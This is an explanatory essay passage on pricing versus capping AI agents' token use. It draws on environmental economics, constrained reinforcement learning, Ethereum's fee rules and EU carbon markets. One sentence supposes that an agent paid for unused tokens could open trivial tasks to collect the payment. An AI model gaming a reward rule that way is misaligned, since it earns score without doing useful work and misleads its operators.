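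Separate, adjustable prices seem to have helped. On a test about films, the full system answered 87.3% of questions correctly. With fixed multipliers, it answered 84.6% correctly, took 6% longer and explored 15% more links. After training, an operator can run the same system with fixed prices or with caps.

However, the learned prices did not reliably keep the system within its limits. In a test with tight budgets for links and delay, Zhao and colleagues report a feasibility rate of 34%, compared with 12% for training without multipliers. Even the average delay exceeded its budget, at 0.738 against 0.7. In cap mode, ordinary code guarantees the limit by counting what the agents have used and stopping them when they reach it.

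### Lower charges for harder problems

The multiplier in this kind of training is only loosely a price per token. *LACONIC*'s training method compares several answers to the same problem and divides the differences in score by how much the scores vary. When all the answers are correct, their scores differ only because of length, so any multiplier above zero creates the same pressure to shorten the ones over budget. When some answers are wrong, a small multiplier has little effect.

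Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, deliberately vary the penalty per token across problems. Their method, Adaptive Length Penalty, has the model attempt each problem several times and multiplies the penalty by the share of attempts that succeed, so extra tokens are penalized more on problems the model solves more often. A small minimum penalty remains even if every attempt fails.

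The method cut average token use by about 50% without a significant loss of accuracy. To see where the savings came from, the researchers combined three sets of math problems and ranked the problems by how often each model solved them. They compared their model with the original and with four others that earlier methods had made more concise.

| Model | How training limited length | Tokens on hard problems relative to easy ones |
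|---|---|---|
| Original model | No limit on length | 2.41 |
| L1-Exact | Follow an exact length given in the prompt | 1.01 |
| L1-Max | Stay below a maximum given in the prompt | 1.36 |
| ThinkPrune | Cut-offs that tightened in stages | 2.81 |
| R1-Alpha | Penalty on long answers that are correct | 4.57 |
| Adaptive Length Penalty | Charge scaled by the success rate | 5.35 |

"Hard" means the 30% of problems that the model solved least often, and "easy" the 30% it solved most often. The new model spent 21% of its tokens on the easier half of the problems, whereas L1-Exact spent 50%. Xiang and colleagues used published versions of the other models, which had different training data and settings, so the table does not isolate the effect of the penalties. The results still fit the economics, because giving every task the same quantity removes nearly all the variation in length between tasks,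 while methods that penalize length preserve or increase it.

It is less clear that harder problems should have a lower charge, because a single price already gives more tokens to tasks where they are worth more. In the example with two bugs, a charge of $2.60 on the hard bug and $4.60 on the easy one leads the agents to use 9.4 and 3.4 million tokens. The total is still 12.8 million, but the gain over separate caps falls from $4 to $3 because too many tokens have moved to the hard bug. A low success rate may also mean that a problem is beyond the model, in which case a lower charge encourages waste. A lower charge could still be useful in training if a hard problem's few successes tend to be long, since a high charge would discourage them.

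In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) minimise answer length while keeping accuracy above a threshold, using a separate length cap for each question. If the model answers a question correctly at least 80% of the time, its cap falls. If not, the cap returns to the maximum. Averaged over five tests, one model's answers became 65% shorter and its accuracy rose by 15%. This rule also gives the most tokens to questions the model may never solve.

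### When no fixed penalty will do

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that designers should not use fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. One reason is that a penalty sets a trade-off rather than a level, so reaching a particular level takes trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. In one example, it took seven runs to find the penalty that removed half of a neural network's connections.

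In another, they required a classifier to give one category an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 penalties they tried came within a percentage point of that target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adjustable multiplier, 15 reached it. They concede that a finer search would probably have found a suitable penalty.

Their more basic objection is that a suitable penalty may not exist, as with the earlier tasks that produce value only when finished. Suppose an agent can fix any bug with a quick patch that uses 4 million tokens or a rewrite that uses 10 million and is worth $12 more. The rewrite's added value is $2 per extra million tokens, so the agent always rewrites if the penalty per million is below $2 and always patches if it is above. A third method that uses 7 million tokens and is worth $5 more than the patch would be the best choice under a cap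 of 7 million, but the agent would not choose it at any penalty. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same kind of result for a simple mathematical problem in which, at every penalty, the solution either breaks the limit or uses none of the allowance.

The objection doesn't apply if marginal value falls steadily with use, as in the running example, because the problem is then convex. Training a neural network is rarely convex in the network's parameters, but the marginal value of tokens can still fall steadily as more are used.

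With an average budget, even the right penalty may not determine what the agent does. If only the patch and the rewrite are available, the agent could meet an average of 6.4 million tokens by rewriting 40% of the time. At a penalty of exactly $2, it would be willing to do this, but it would be equally willing to rewrite always or never.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in a simple patrol task. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. If the rewards for visiting the regions are low, it spends half its time at the base, which breaks the requirement. If the reward for one region is high, it stays there permanently. If all three places give the same reward, every way of moving around scores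 equally well.

They solve this by continuing to adjust the multipliers after training. The agent learns to act under every combination of rewards and receives the current combination as an input. When it has visited a region too rarely, the reward for going there rises until the agent goes. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this method meets the requirements in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward, provided that some policy meets every requirement by some margin, rewards are bounded and the agent's experience gives unbiased estimates of them. In a larger version with four regions, all 100 test runs met the requirements.

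For the coding agent, the penalty would rise above $2 after a few rewrites and fall below it after a few patches. Unlike a fixed penalty, the multiplier reflects past overspending. This difference matters less when tasks vary. If the extra value of a rewrite differs from bug to bug, a fixed penalty leads to rewrites on the bugs where they are worth most, and average use changes gradually with the penalty. Ties are mainly a problem when an agent repeats the same task many times.

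Penalties can also work better if the agent has more information. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that, when the agent has a fuller description of its situation, any penalty above a certain size leads to a policy that meets a limit on average cost. A large penalty may still make the agent too cautious to make the best use of that limit.

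Ramirez and colleagues advise using penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements. This is close to Weitzman's rule, since a requirement is in effect a level beyond which harm rises very steeply. But they take that level as given, while Weitzman asks how much a designer loses by setting it before knowing the facts. Their advice works better when the limit is known, like the size of a disk, than when somebody guessed it, as with a token budget.

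They also argue that a constraint makes it easier to hold people accountable. Raising a cap from 6.4 to 8 million tokens openly relaxes the limit. Lowering a penalty from $3.60 to $2 has the same effect on average use in the running example, but it can be mistaken for routine tuning.

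## Combining a penalty with a ceiling

A designer can combine a penalty and a cap on the same agent, which economists call a hybrid instrument. The coding agent might lose $3.60 from its score for every million tokens and have to stop at eight million. If the designer chooses the numbers well, a hybrid never does worse than a penalty or a cap alone, because the designer can reproduce either one by setting the cap too high to reach or the penalty to zero.

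A penalty or a cap alone is usually not the best rule, because each misstates how harm changes with use. In the flat case of the running example, marginal harm is 2 + 0.25*x* dollars per million tokens. The $3.60 penalty is set as if marginal harm were constant, and the cap as if it were zero up to 6.4 million tokens and unlimited after that. On a hard bug, the best level of use is 8 million tokens, but the penalty leads to 8.4 million and the cap to 6.4 million. A better rule would lead to a level between those two.

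The possible gain from combining the two rules is largest when marginal harm is exactly as steep as marginal value. Weitzman's Δ is then zero, which means only that the penalty and the cap do equally well. With both slopes at 1, each loses $1 per task compared with a designer who knew the shock in advance. The better of the two loses only 10 cents when *h* is 0.25 and 40 cents when *h* is 4.

The table compares four rules in the flat case. The last column adds the risk that the agent crashes the shared server by using more than eight million tokens, at a cost of $100.

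| Rule | Use on a hard bug (millions) | Use on an easy bug (millions) | Advantage over the cap ($ per task) | Advantage if the server can crash ($ per task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 6.4 million | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of $3.60 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 1.50 | −48.50 |
| Penalty of $3.60 and ceiling of 8 million | 8.0 | 4.4 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Penalty equal to marginal harm | 8.0 | 4.8 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

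The ceiling adds only 5 cents to what the flat penalty achieves if there is no crash, but it is worth $50 per task if there is one. The penalty that follows marginal harm also avoids the crash, but only because the best level on a hard bug happens to be eight million tokens. If tokens were worth 50 cents more per million, the agent would use 8.4 million and crash the server, unless the designer had included the crash in the penalty.

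### Allowances with a price on either side

Marc Roberts and Michael Spence worked out an early hybrid in *Effluent Charges and Licenses Under Uncertainty* (1976). Each polluter holds allowances. It pays a fee on each unit it emits beyond its allowances and receives a smaller payment for each allowance it leaves unused. Kaplow and Shavell write in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002) that Roberts and Spence showed that this mix of a flat tax and a quantity limit does better than either alone.

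For the coding agent, the designer could set an allowance of 6.4 million tokens, charge $4 for each million above it and pay $3.20 for each million below it. The agent then uses the best number of tokens on both hard and easy bugs. On a hard bug, it goes over its allowance and stops at 8 million, where further tokens are worth only $4 per million. On an easy bug, it stops at 4.8 million, where another million would be worth less than the $3.20 it earns by not using them.

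The scheme works because it approximates the harm line with two steps, one at $3.20 and one at $4. The match is not always exact. If the shock were $3 instead of $2, the agent would use 9 million tokens on a hard bug when 8.8 million would be best, compared with 9.4 million under the flat penalty. More steps would bring the charge closer to the line. In an appendix, Roberts and Spence analysed permits that each carry their own usage fee. As Kaplow and Shavell describe it, the fee on the first permit equals the harm from the first unit of pollution, the fee on the second equals the harm from the second unit, and so on. After firms have traded the permits, the last unit each firm emits costs it the marginal harm at the total level of pollution.

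Paying an agent for unused tokens gives it the same incentive to economise as charging it for used ones, because each million tokens changes its score by the same amount either way. But an agent that can choose its own tasks might open trivial ones to collect the payment. Charging $3.20 from the first token avoids this.

A simpler hybrid keeps the fee but drops the payment. The government sets a cap but sells extra permits at a fixed price, so emitting one more tonne never costs more than that price. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer 1997) applied Weitzman's comparison to climate change, and a 2002 article by Pizer examined this hybrid. In the running example, an allowance of 6.4 million tokens with extra tokens at $4 per million gives the right result on hard bugs, but on easy bugs the agent has no reason to use less than its allowance. The rule gains 80 cents per task over the plain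 cap, half of what the full scheme gains.

This hybrid and the penalty with a ceiling give very different results on an extreme task. Suppose a bug raises marginal value by $5, to 15 − *x*. If the agent can always buy more tokens at $4 per million, it uses 11 million and crashes the server. Under the $3.60 penalty with a ceiling, it stops at eight million however valuable the work is. A price ceiling protects the polluter from very high costs, which may be the more important protection for carbon, since one year's emissions hardly change marginal harm. A designer worried about a crash needs a quantity ceiling, which protects everyone else from very high use.

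### A penalty that follows the harm

Kaplow and Shavell argue that the choice between prices and quantities is largely artificial. Weitzman's result holds only if the regulator has to charge the same rate on every unit even though the harm per unit changes. If the tax on each unit instead equals the harm from that unit, a firm compares its own costs with the harm at every level of pollution and stops at the best level, whatever its costs turn out to be. A fixed quantity cannot achieve this because it works like a tax with a rate of zero up to the limit and an infinite rate above it, and harm rarely follows that pattern.

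The schedule also requires less information. The designer of the coding agent can write down 2 + 0.25*x* without knowing how hard the bugs are. The $3.60 penalty and the 6.4 million cap are simpler to state, but the designer can't calculate either one without knowing the expected marginal value as well as the harm. If the bugs later become harder, the designer has to revise both numbers but can keep the same schedule.

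Kaplow and Shavell also reject the common view that uncertainty about harm favours a cap. They argue that a benevolent dictator who could see a firm's costs but not the harm would choose the level at which costs plus expected harm are lowest, and that a tax schedule equal to expected harm leads the firm to choose the same level. For example, suppose the designer knows that marginal harm is $3.60 at 6.4 million tokens but thinks its slope is equally likely to be 0.25 or 4. On average, the flat penalty is then $2.25 per task worse than the cap, but a penalty that rises at the average slope of 2.125 is 64 cents per task better than the cap.

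When the slope of the penalty is zero, the rule is Weitzman's price. As the slope increases, the agent's use varies less from task to task, and when the slope is very steep, the rule is in effect a cap.

Weitzman only briefly justified the restriction to flat rates, calling them "simple messages, easily comprehended, traditionally employed, and frequently contrasted". Kaplow and Shavell reply that people already pay income tax at rates that rise with income and look up what they owe in a table.

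### What the argument leaves out

Complicated rules take work to write, explain and check, and Kaplow and Shavell say they have not considered administrative costs or politics. In the flat case, the rising penalty gains only 10 cents per task over the flat one, so a modest amount of extra work would cancel the benefit. This objection is weaker for software than for factories, because a rising charge is just another term in a formula. Cursor already trains its coding model under a penalty whose rate changes during a run, although that rate falls as the run gets longer. Getting an agent to respond correctly to a rate that keeps changing is the harder problem.

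The designer also has to know how much harm each additional unit of use causes. Baumol and Oates objected in 1971, in a passage Kang quotes, that it is usually hard to put a reasonable money value on the damage from one more unit of pollution. This objection applies to every instrument. A designer who underestimates marginal harm by $1 at all levels of use will set the cap, the flat penalty or the rising penalty too leniently, and will lose 40 cents per task under any of the three.

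An error about the slope doesn't change the cap or the flat penalty, as long as the designer is right about marginal harm at 6.4 million tokens. It does change the rising penalty. If the true slope is 0.25 and the designer believes it is 1, the agent under a rising penalty uses 7.4 million tokens on a hard bug and 5.4 million on an easy one. The rising penalty is then better than the cap by about $1.38 per task, while the flat penalty is better than the cap by $1.50. A designer who knows only that harm rises slowly may do just as well with a flat rate.

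Kang's worst-case analysis is a more fundamental reply. In it, a regulator who fears that the heaviest users do all the harm chooses a ceiling even when any schedule is allowed. Kaplow and Shavell's schedule does not guard against that case, because they assume that harm and control costs are unrelated. They think this is usually realistic, since how a pollutant affects the body has little to do with the technology for removing it.

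Kang's extension narrows the disagreement. When a regulator knows the minimum benefit of a unit of a good but the maximum is very large, the best policy is a flat subsidy equal to the minimum benefit, combined with a minimum quantity. For a harmful good, the same reasoning gives a flat charge equal to the minimum harm, combined with a ceiling. Suppose harm per token does not depend on use, averages $3.60 per million across hard and easy bugs, and is at least $2.60 per million on every bug. With a charge of $2.60 per million and a ceiling of 7.4 million tokens, the agent uses 7.4 million on hard bugs and 5.4 million on easy ones, the same amounts as under the two-rate penalty described earlier for this case. A cautious designer can therefore choose a penalty with a ceiling even when more complicated schedules are available.

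### When the threshold is in the wrong place

How well the four rules in the table perform depends partly on the designer knowing that the server crashes above eight million tokens. If it actually crashes above 7.5 million, the penalty with a ceiling of eight million and the penalty that follows marginal harm both crash it on every hard bug. Both then do more than $48 per task worse than the cap of 6.4 million, which avoids the crash by luck. If the server can handle nine million, the mistake costs nothing, because eight million is still the best level on a hard bug.

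Because the errors are so unequal, the designer should leave a margin. Lowering the ceiling from 8 million to 7.5 million tokens costs about 8 cents per task, and lowering it to 7 million costs about 31 cents. The first half million costs little because the agent was near the best level, where small changes make little difference. If the server would keep crashing on every hard bug, a ceiling of 7 million is worth its cost when the chance that the threshold lies between 7 and 8 million is at least 0.6%.

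That calculation assumes that nobody learns from a crash. A designer who notices the first crash and then lowers the ceiling loses $100 only once. In that case, starting with the lower ceiling is worth its cost over 100 bugs only if the chance is above about 24%. Large margins therefore make most sense for harm that the designer could not detect or undo, such as a leak of personal data. For a test server that restarts in a minute, setting the ceiling near the best guess and correcting it later may be better.

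A penalty equal to expected harm would handle an uncertain threshold in much the same way. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between seven and nine million tokens, the penalty rises by $50 per million tokens in that range. The agent then always stops by seven million, so the penalty is effectively a ceiling.

A difference remains if the agent misjudges its own work. Suppose it overestimates the value of further tokens by $2 per million and faces a penalty that follows marginal harm but leaves out the crash. It uses 9.6 million tokens on a hard bug and crashes the server. Combining the $3.60 penalty with an enforced ceiling of eight million tokens prevents this and still beats the cap by 80 cents per task. Adding a $100 charge for crossing eight million would also stop this agent, but only if it took the charge into account, while the ceiling works either way.

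### How Ethereum charges for computation

When many agents share a server, the penalty rate shouldn't rise with each agent's own use. A million tokens causes the same delay whichever agent uses it, so every agent should face the same rate. Suppose a large group has equal numbers of hard and easy bugs, and marginal harm is $3.60 when average use is 6.4 million tokens. A flat charge of $3.60 produces the best levels of use, which are 8.4 million tokens on hard bugs and 4.4 million on easy ones. Separate rising penalties lead to 8 million and 4.8 million instead, which loses 8 cents per task.

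The right rate depends on total use, which no agent knows when it decides how much to use. Kaplow and Shavell discuss the same problem for firms that pollute the same air. They suggest that the government announce a flat rate for each period and correct it for the next period after seeing the total. Ethereum has priced computation in roughly this way since August 2021.

Ethereum is a blockchain, a record of transactions that a network of computers maintains, and it can also run programs. It measures the work each transaction requires in units called gas. Computers called validators take turns gathering transactions into blocks, and each block has a gas limit. This is partly because large blocks take longer to spread through the network and need more powerful computers, which would exclude some participants.

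A transaction therefore imposes a cost on the rest of the network that neither its sender nor the validator has to take into account. In his slides *Transaction fee economics*, Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who proposed Ethereum in 2013, treated this cost as an externality like pollution and applied Weitzman's comparison to it. He concluded that the best policy is rarely a pure price or a pure quantity, and suggested a minimum fee that adjusts to keep blocks half full.

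Buterin also tried to measure the curves. According to Digitopoly's *Buterin on blockchain transaction fee economics* (2018), his estimates showed a U-shaped marginal social cost, which falls and then rises as blocks get larger, so Weitzman's formula has no single value of *h*. Where the curve falls, *h* is negative and the case for a price is especially strong, while a steep enough rise would favour a limit. One reader of *DRAFT*, Buterin's position paper on resource pricing, commented that many Bitcoin supporters would think the curve should be steeper, because very large blocks could be catastrophic if they split the network.

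At the time, Ethereum relied on a block limit alone, and users bid against one another for space. The reform that replaced this system, EIP-1559, has what Roughgarden (2020) calls "tightly coupled" parts, including blocks of variable size and a base fee that every transaction must pay. After each block, the fee changes according to the formula

new fee = old fee × [1 + (gas used − target)/(8 × target)]

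When the reform took effect, the target was 15 million gas per block and the hard limit was 30 million. The fee rises by 12.5% after a full block, falls by 12.5% after an empty one, and stays the same after a block at the target. Six full blocks in a row are enough to double it. The network can change both the target and the limit, and people have since campaigned for a larger limit.

Within one block, the fee is fixed and use can vary up to the hard limit. Over many blocks, the fee rises or falls until average use returns to the target. Ethereum's *EIP 1559 FAQ* compares the system to a fixed fee over short periods and a cap over long ones, and cites Weitzman's paper to defend the design.

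The network destroys the base fee instead of giving it to validators. A validator who received the fee could fill blocks with worthless transactions, paying the fees to itself, and push up the price that others pay next. Senders can add a tip to encourage a validator to include a transaction quickly. Like an agent's penalty, the destroyed fee raises no money for the people who bear the harm.

The history of the block limit shows why it matters who controls a ceiling. Before the reform, each validator could move the limit up or down by 0.1% per block. Validators had invested heavily in the network, so they were expected to act in its long-term interest. Ndiaye (2025) argues in *Blockchain Fee Policies* that they often colluded to change capacity instead. In April 2021 Sparkpool, which had 23.5% of the network's computing power, announced that it was raising the limit to 15 million. When asked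 whether the developers had given permission, it answered that it needed their advice, "not permission".

The limit was also useful in emergencies. In September 2016, it fell from 4.7 million gas to 1 million during an attack that flooded the network with traffic. It fell to 500,000 in October as a precaution before a security upgrade, rose to 3 million afterwards, and halved the next day when another attack began. Weitzman thought emergencies favour quantities. Kaplow and Shavell doubt this, because a government can announce a higher tax as quickly as a lower limit. The Ethereum episode fits Weitzman's view better, although it doesn't show how well a sudden rise in fees would have worked.

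### What Ndiaye's estimates show

Ndiaye, in *Blockchain Price vs. Quantity Controls*, models the choice between a fixed minimum fee and a fixed block size. In the version where only validators' profits count, the advantage of the fee is

½(ε − 1)(σ²/ε − 2*c*)

Here ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand falls when the fee rises by 1%. σ² is the variance of log demand, and *c* is the covariance between log demand and the log of validators' marginal costs. The result is the logarithm of the ratio of the fee's value to the block limit's value. Uncertain demand favours the fee when ε is above 1, because a fixed fee lets the network sell more space when more people want it. A positive covariance favours the limit, because the fee would then produce the largest blocks when they cost most to process.

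This is the same kind of covariance correction as in the agent formula. Even a small covariance can remove the fee's advantage. With Ndiaye's preferred elasticity estimate of 12.62, the fee loses its advantage once the covariance exceeds about 4% of the variance of demand. Ndiaye argues that the covariance is close to zero on Ethereum because validators' marginal costs have been nearly constant since 2022, when the network changed how it selects them.

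The model gives only limited support for using penalties on agents. It takes the maximum block size as given and leaves out any social cost that rises with use, which *h* measures. The fee does best when validators have a lot of bargaining power, but an operator who sets rules for its own agents doesn't have to bargain with them over profits. If the designer cares only about hitting a particular block size, a limit does better in the model.

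Ethereum's users pay fees in its own currency, and Ndiaye finds that swings in the currency's value weaken the case for a fee, because the real price changes even when the fee is fixed. A penalty in score points has the same weakness if the value of a point changes between training runs.

Ndiaye's estimate of how fast the fee should move is more directly useful. The best adjustment rate is one divided by the elasticity of demand. If use is 10% above target and a 1% rise in the fee reduces demand by about 12.6%, the fee needs to rise by only about 0.8%. Ethereum's formula raises it by 1.25%, which pushes use about 6% below the target.

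To estimate the elasticity, Ndiaye took a random sample of 100,000 blocks from August 2021 to July 2023 and used each transaction's price as a measure of its value to the sender. The 7,252 blocks within 5% of the target gave a best rate of 7.92%, and other choices of data gave rates between 6.14% and 11%, all below the 12.5% in Ethereum's formula. Ndiaye also cites simulations by Leonardos and colleagues in which use settled near the target only at rates below 8%.

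The sample leaves out people unwilling to pay the base fee and transactions still waiting for a place in a block. Demand therefore probably looks less elastic than it is, and Ndiaye regards the estimated rate as an upper bound. This strengthens the conclusion that Ethereum's fee moves too fast, at least if a transaction's price is a good guide to its value. But the best speed also depends on how long changes in demand last. In *Optimal Dynamic Fees for Blockchain Resources*, Crapis, Moallemi and Wang design fees that balance a quick response to lasting shifts against the risk of reacting to noise in a single block.

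### Setting the penalty and the ceiling for an agent

For the coding agent, the equivalent is a penalty that governs ordinary tasks and a ceiling that stops the rare task before its token use becomes dangerous. The designer should choose the two together. The $3.60 penalty was a compromise between the best penalties for hard bugs ($4 per million tokens) and easy bugs ($3.20). With a ceiling of 8 million tokens to limit use on hard bugs, the designer can lower the penalty to $3.20. The agent then uses 8 million tokens on hard bugs and 4.8 million on easy ones, the best level in each case. The hybrid gains $1.60 per task over the cap, as much as the penalty that follows marginal harm.

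Real bugs have more than two levels of difficulty, so a designer shouldn't lower the penalty that far. With a $3.20 penalty, the agent uses 7.8 million tokens on a bug that raises marginal value by $1, when 7.2 million would be best, and the ceiling doesn't prevent this. In general, a designer should set the penalty to suit tasks that finish below the ceiling and set the ceiling to suit tasks that reach it.

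If there is a known danger point, the ceiling should be below it, with a wider margin the less sure the designer is of where it lies. If harm only rises gradually, the ceiling should be where marginal harm equals the average marginal value on the tasks that reach it. A low ceiling can cost a little on some tasks but protects against a large loss. Suppose one bug in fifty raises marginal value by $5 and the server turns out not to crash. The best level on that bug is 10.4 million tokens, so stopping at eight million costs about $3 more than the $3.60 penalty alone would, or 6 cents per task when spread over all fifty. That is worth paying to avoid even a slight risk of a $100 crash. The ceiling would cost much more if the work were worth nothing until the bug was fixed. In that case, the agent might save its work at the ceiling and ask a person for more tokens.

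The ceiling has to be far enough above normal use for the penalty to matter. With a ceiling of 6.4 million tokens, the $3.60 penalty affects only the easy bugs, and the hybrid gains 75 cents per task instead of $1.55. Ethereum's original limit was twice its target. Ndiaye recommends a limit at least 2.83 times the target, to reduce validators' incentive to fill blocks with transactions that extract money from other users. That reason doesn't apply to the coding agent, so the ratio isn't a guide for it. The agent's ceiling of eight million tokens is only 1.25 times the 6.4 million it uses on average under the $3.60 penalty alone.

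A designer who doesn't know the right penalty can set a target for average use and adjust the penalty to meet it, as Ethereum does. In the running example without a ceiling, each $1 added to the penalty reduces average use by a million tokens, so the designer should ideally raise the penalty by $1 for each million tokens above the target and lower it by $1 for each million below. Changing it by more than $2 per million would make use swing further from the target each time. With small batches, even $1 per million is too much. Average use in a batch of four independent bugs typically differs from its long-run level by a million tokens by chance, so the designer would often change the penalty by about $1 when it didn't need to change.

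The adjustment should apply only to the penalty. If a run of hard bugs also raised the ceiling, the agent would lose its protection just when it was using the most tokens. The designer should move the ceiling when they learn something about the server. Records of tasks that stopped at the ceiling are little help here, because they show that further tokens were worth more than the penalty, but not how much more, or what would have happened at nine million. To see what happens at higher token use, the designer could raise the ceiling on a spare machine, where a crash would not affect anyone else.

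## Carbon taxes and carbon markets in practice, and the AI proposals modelled on them

Finland and Poland introduced the first carbon taxes in 1990, and the European Union opened its carbon market in 2005. Governments have since tried many mixtures of price and cap, often changing the rules. Their experience shows how each instrument tends to go wrong, and designers limiting an AI agent's resource use could run into some of the same problems. That experience is a poor test of Weitzman's formula, though, because nobody can run the same economy once under a tax and once under a cap.

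According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), there were 87 carbon pricing policies in May 2026, covering just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. They raised more than $107 billion in 2025, up from less than $30 billion in 2016. The World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard* divides the 87 into 47 taxes and 40 trading systems. The taxes cover only 4% of global emissions, while the trading systems cover 25%.

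Trading systems raised over $80 billion of the 2025 carbon pricing revenue and taxes raised $27 billion, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. That is roughly $6 for each tonne under a trading system and $13 for each taxed tonne. Trading systems raise less per tonne partly because governments give many permits away.

The count makes hard caps look more common than they are. The World Bank lists Germany's and Austria's systems for transport and heating fuels as trading systems, but their prices are fixed, so they work much like taxes. China's national system, which covers about half of the country's emissions, hands out permits in proportion to output, so the total rises when factories produce more. A cap of 6.4 million tokens per bug has the same weakness, because total use still doubles if the agent takes on twice as many bugs.

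### A cap set without knowing demand

The EU market covers power stations, heavy industry and flights within Europe. A company needs one permit (an "allowance") for each tonne it emits. Clean Energy Wire's *Understanding the European Union's Emissions Trading Systems (EU ETS)* gives the fine for emitting without an allowance as €100 per tonne. The cap depends on inspections and fines, whereas the software around an AI agent can simply stop the agent.

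In the first two trading periods, from 2005 to 2012, governments issued large numbers of permits and gave most of them away. The price of first-period permits fell to zero in 2007 because companies had more than they needed and could not carry them into the next period.

A designer could make the same mistake by setting a cap too high. With no limit, the coding agent in the running example uses 12 million tokens on a hard bug and 8 million on an easy one, so a cap of 12 million doesn't change its use and has a shadow price of zero. A penalty reduces use even when it is much too low. At 50 cents per million tokens, when the best rate is $3.60, the agent uses half a million fewer tokens on every bug, which is worth about $2.09 per task in the flat case.

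The second collapse came from a shock to demand. After the 2008 financial crisis, emissions fell faster than anyone had planned for, and steel production dropped by 28% in a year. The permit price fell from €30 in 2008 to €2.75 in 2013. By then the surplus was about 2.1 billion permits (Latvian Presidency of the Council of the EU, *Latvian presidency reaches a deal on market stability reserve*), more than the market's emissions in a year.

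Some fall in the price was appropriate, because the same cap takes less effort to meet when factories close. But the harm from another tonne of carbon had barely changed, so the reward for avoiding that tonne should not have fallen by nine-tenths. A tax would have kept the reward in place, and emissions would have fallen further during the recession. Under the cap, companies could save their surplus permits and emit more later.

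### The reserve

The EU first tried postponing the sale of 900 million permits due for auction in 2014–2016. It later decided to put them in a new market stability reserve, which began operating in January 2019. The reserve takes permits out of future auctions when too many are in circulation, currently at a rate of 24%, and returns some when there are too few.

Ethereum's rule adjusts the price directly, whereas the European reserve adjusts the number of permits and leaves the market to find the price.

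Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled permits in the reserve above a threshold. According to a European Parliament summary, the threshold was originally the number of permits auctioned in the previous year, but a later law fixed it at 400 million from 2024. The EU has cancelled 3.2 billion permits so far, about one and a half times the surplus of 2013. The EU can therefore lower the cap after setting it, as well as raise it.

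Prices recovered once companies saw that permits would become scarce. They rose from €9.68 in 2018 to about €100 in early 2023, fell to around €60 a year later and were €73 in the World Bank's 2026 figures. The fall was partly due to shrinking demand from industry, cheaper gas and the EU's decision to sell some permits early to fund its plan to reduce dependence on Russian fuel.

European law also has a price trigger. Under the original rule, S&P Global reported, the European Commission could add permits if the price stayed above three times its average of the previous two years for at least six months, but this never happened. In 2022 negotiators lowered the multiple to 2.4 and made the release of 75 million permits automatic. The trigger guards against a sudden jump in price, but a slow rise may never set it off because the average rises too.

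### What changed in 2026

Several changes to the European system were under way by late 2026, and they had got to very different stages.

| Change | Stage in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cancel permits only above 700 million in the reserve, instead of 400 million | Negotiators agreed in October and Parliament approved in November; the Council also has to confirm |
| Reduce the cap more slowly after 2030 and halve the rate at which the reserve takes in permits | Commission proposal, under negotiation |
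| Release more permits in the second market when its price is high | Ministers gave final approval in October |
| Start the second market in 2028 instead of 2027 | Agreed, though some governments want a longer delay |

The Commission had proposed indefinitely stopping the cancellation of allowances as a short-term response to high energy prices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). Negotiators for Parliament and the member states compromised by keeping cancellation but raising the threshold. Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve* records 403 members of Parliament in favour, 78 against and 146 abstaining.

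The larger reform dates from 17 July. Under current rules the cap falls by 4.3% a year, rising to 4.4% from 2028, and would reach zero in about 2039. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) calls this path unrealistic after 2030 and proposes 3.7% a year until 2035 and then 1.7% until 2040. The reserve would absorb permits at a rate of 12% instead of 24%. The Commission presents this as an adjustment to a shrinking market, but the lower rate would also leave any future surplus in circulation for longer, and the reserve was meant to remove such surpluses.

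In *Q&A*, Dwyer (2026) reports that the environmental group WWF estimates the plan would allow two billion extra tonnes of emissions, while a Green member of the European Parliament estimates 1.4 billion. Ireland, which chairs the governments' negotiations, wants agreement by the end of the year, whereas an earlier Council document gave the first quarter of 2027 as the target. Euronews' *EU's 2040 climate target at risk as bloc waters down carbon market* (2026) reports that by mid-November a leaked compromise would have given industry further protection from carbon costs.

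The second market will cover fuel for road transport and buildings, and fuel sellers will have to hold the permits. Its reserve does respond to price. According to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026), the reserve will release 40 million permits, twice the number in the original rules, if a permit costs more than €45 in 2020 prices. Brussels Signal's *Council and Parliament strike deal on ETS2 market stability reserve* (2026) puts the maximum release at 80 million permits a year, from a stock of 600 million that will remain available after 2030.

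This is a soft ceiling, because the price can still go well above €45 in any year when drivers and households want more than 80 million extra permits. A true ceiling would require the EU to sell as many as they wanted. At the maximum rate, the stock would last seven and a half years.

The market has not opened yet, and governments are still arguing about when it should. They postponed it by a year because they feared higher fuel bills, and energy prices have since risen again because of the war in Iran. In November the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wrote to the Commission opposing any further delay. Clean Energy Wire's *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price* (2026) reports a German magazine's view that Merz was mainly concerned about competitiveness. German companies already pay a national price of €55 to €65 per tonne on these fuels, while companies in many other member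 states pay nothing.

### Why prices stay near the floor or the ceiling

California's carbon market has had limits on the price from the start. The state will not auction permits below a floor price, and since 2021 it has offered as many extra permits as companies need at a ceiling price. In 2025 the floor was about $26 per tonne and the ceiling about $95. The World Bank gives a price of $29 for 2026, far closer to the floor.

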